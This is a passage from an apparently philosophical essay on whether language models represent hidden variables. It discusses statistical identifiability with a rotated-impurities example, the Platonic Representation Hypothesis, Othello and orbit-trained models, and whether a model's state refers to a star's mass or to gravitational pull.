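The training task can give a separate reason to expect that a model doesn't represent a hidden variable. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) argues that a language model never learns a distinction that never helps it predict the next token. This gives researchers a reason to doubt that a stone sorter has a carbon state if carbon never helped it predict a label. Activations can still carry information that no training rewarded, as in the untrained Othello network, but carrying information isn't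 the same as representing something.

A network that can't tell a diamond from a perfect lookalike may still have a state for whatever underlies their appearance. The latent-variable sorter has such a state, yet it can't tell the two stones apart until it receives a chemist's report.

### Different hidden variables, the same data

Researchers who test for a hidden variable usually assume there is one correct set of variables. The data alone may not determine that set, no matter how much there is. Statisticians call hidden variables identifiable if the distribution of the observations, together with stated assumptions, determines what they are.

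Suppose a collection of stones varies in two impurities. Let *z*₁ and *z*₂ be their amounts, measured from the average, and suppose they are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. A camera measures brightness, *x*₁, and yellowness, *x*₂:

*x*₁ = *z*₁ + *z*₂

*x*₂ = *z*₂ − *z*₁

Now define two other variables by turning the axes through 45 degrees:

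*u*₁ = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)/√2

*u*₂ = (*z*₂ − *z*₁)/√2

The probability density of a pair of independent standard normal variables depends only on the sum of their squares. Since *u*₁² + *u*₂² = *z*₁² + *z*₂², the new variables are also independent and standard normal, and the measurements are simply

*x*₁ = √2 *u*₁ and *x*₂ = √2 *u*₂

In the original account, each impurity affects both measurements, while in the rotated account brightness and yellowness have separate causes. Both accounts predict the same measurements with the same probabilities, as does an account rotated through any other angle. A model trained on the camera's output could use any of these pairs of variables and predict equally well.

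Extra assumptions can remove the ambiguity. A method called independent component analysis can recover the hidden variables, apart from their order, scale and sign, if they are independent, at most one is normally distributed, and the measurements are reversible weighted sums of them. For example, suppose each impurity is equally likely to be +1 or −1. Brightness is then 2, 0 or −2, and yellowness is zero whenever brightness is nonzero. Because brightness and yellowness are no longer independent, they can't have separate, independent causes, which rules out the rotated account.

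When the measurements combine the hidden variables nonlinearly, the variables' independence is generally not enough to identify them. Researchers might then use a further observation, such as which mine a stone came from, if the distributions of the impurities differ enough between mines. They might also restrict how the variables can combine.

Experiments also help. If a chemist removes all variation in *z*₁, brightness and yellowness always match, because both equal *z*₂. Changing only *u*₁ or only *u*₂ could not have that effect.

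Hidden Markov processes raise the same problem. If mine A has two shafts that produce identical mixtures of stones, we can count them as one hidden state or two without changing any prediction. Researchers who find a two-state belief in a network can't tell from it how many mines or shafts there are.

Identifying a variable mathematically also doesn't identify the substance behind it. Independent component analysis might recover the amount of an impurity from the camera's output, but it would recover the same numbers in a twin country where a different element had the same effects.

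### Do models converge on reality?

In their Platonic Representation Hypothesis, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that as models become more capable, they converge on a shared statistical model of the reality behind their data, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. If this were true, researchers might have less reason to worry about all the variables that would fit the data equally well.

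The evidence comes from comparing which things two models represent as similar. Suppose we have 1,000 photographs with captions. For one photograph, we find the ten others with the most similar activations in a vision model, then do the same for its caption in a language model. If four of the ten captions belong to the ten photographs, the overlap is 0.4. Huh and colleagues found that overlap between vision and language models tended to grow as the models became more capable, though it remained far from complete.

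Controlled experiments give the hypothesis some support. Yuan and Søgaard found that their seven models learned very similar features of the Othello board, and researchers have found belief-state patterns in both transformers and recurrent networks. The orbit models are a counterexample to any simple version of the hypothesis. Liu and colleagues gave transformers the same kind of orbits but different amounts of memory, and which variables were easiest to read from the models depended on the amount of memory. The model with the better forecasts encoded the ellipse more precisely than the force. A defender could fairly answer that the ellipse is as real as the force, but then we can't infer from convergence on reality which of its features a model will represent.

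Critics also object that the models may be converging because their training data are alike. The seven Othello models all learned the same game. Photographs and captions are less obviously alike, but people produced both, and people tend to photograph and describe the same things. A defender can reply that convergence should become more general as models learn from satellite images, medical scans and protein structures. But people also designed the instruments that collect these data and chose what to measure with them. Agreement between models trained on such data is some evidence that the patterns they share are real, but much weaker evidence that any capable system would find the same ones.

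The objection matters even more for hidden structure, because two models can agree about everything in their data without either representing what produced it. The diamond-trained and twinstone-trained networks are identical, so they have converged completely, yet one learned from carbon crystals and the other from stones with no carbon.

### Which lookalikes remain

The original puzzle was whether a category can refer to hidden structure that the model doesn't represent. This puzzle doesn't arise in Othello, because the model has a state for whose disc is on a square and uses it to predict moves. The move list also determines the board, so two games with the same list can't leave different discs on the board. If the state is wrong about a disc, we can explain the mistake without appealing to anything the model couldn't represent.

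Vafa and colleagues' orbit model was trained on orbits generated by Newton's law, and its forecasts are extremely accurate. Yet if their interpretation is right, the model doesn't seem to have a general state for gravitational force. If so, accurate prediction is not enough to show that a model represents the cause of what it predicts. The model could still refer to gravity without representing it, because an externalist could argue that some state in the model refers to gravity because gravity shaped that state.

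The same puzzle could arise even for a model that clearly represented the cause of the orbits. A small planet's acceleration is *GM*/*r*², where *G* measures the strength of gravity, *M* is the star's mass, and *r* is the planet's distance from the star. In a universe where gravity was twice as strong and every star had half the mass, the orbits would be exactly the same. A model trained there could have the same parameters as one trained here, including a state that perfectly tracks *GM*. Because *G* is constant within each universe, the state also tracks the star's mass, but the same activation corresponds to a star half as heavy in the other universe. The orbits don't determine whether the state refers to the star's mass or only to the strength of its pull.
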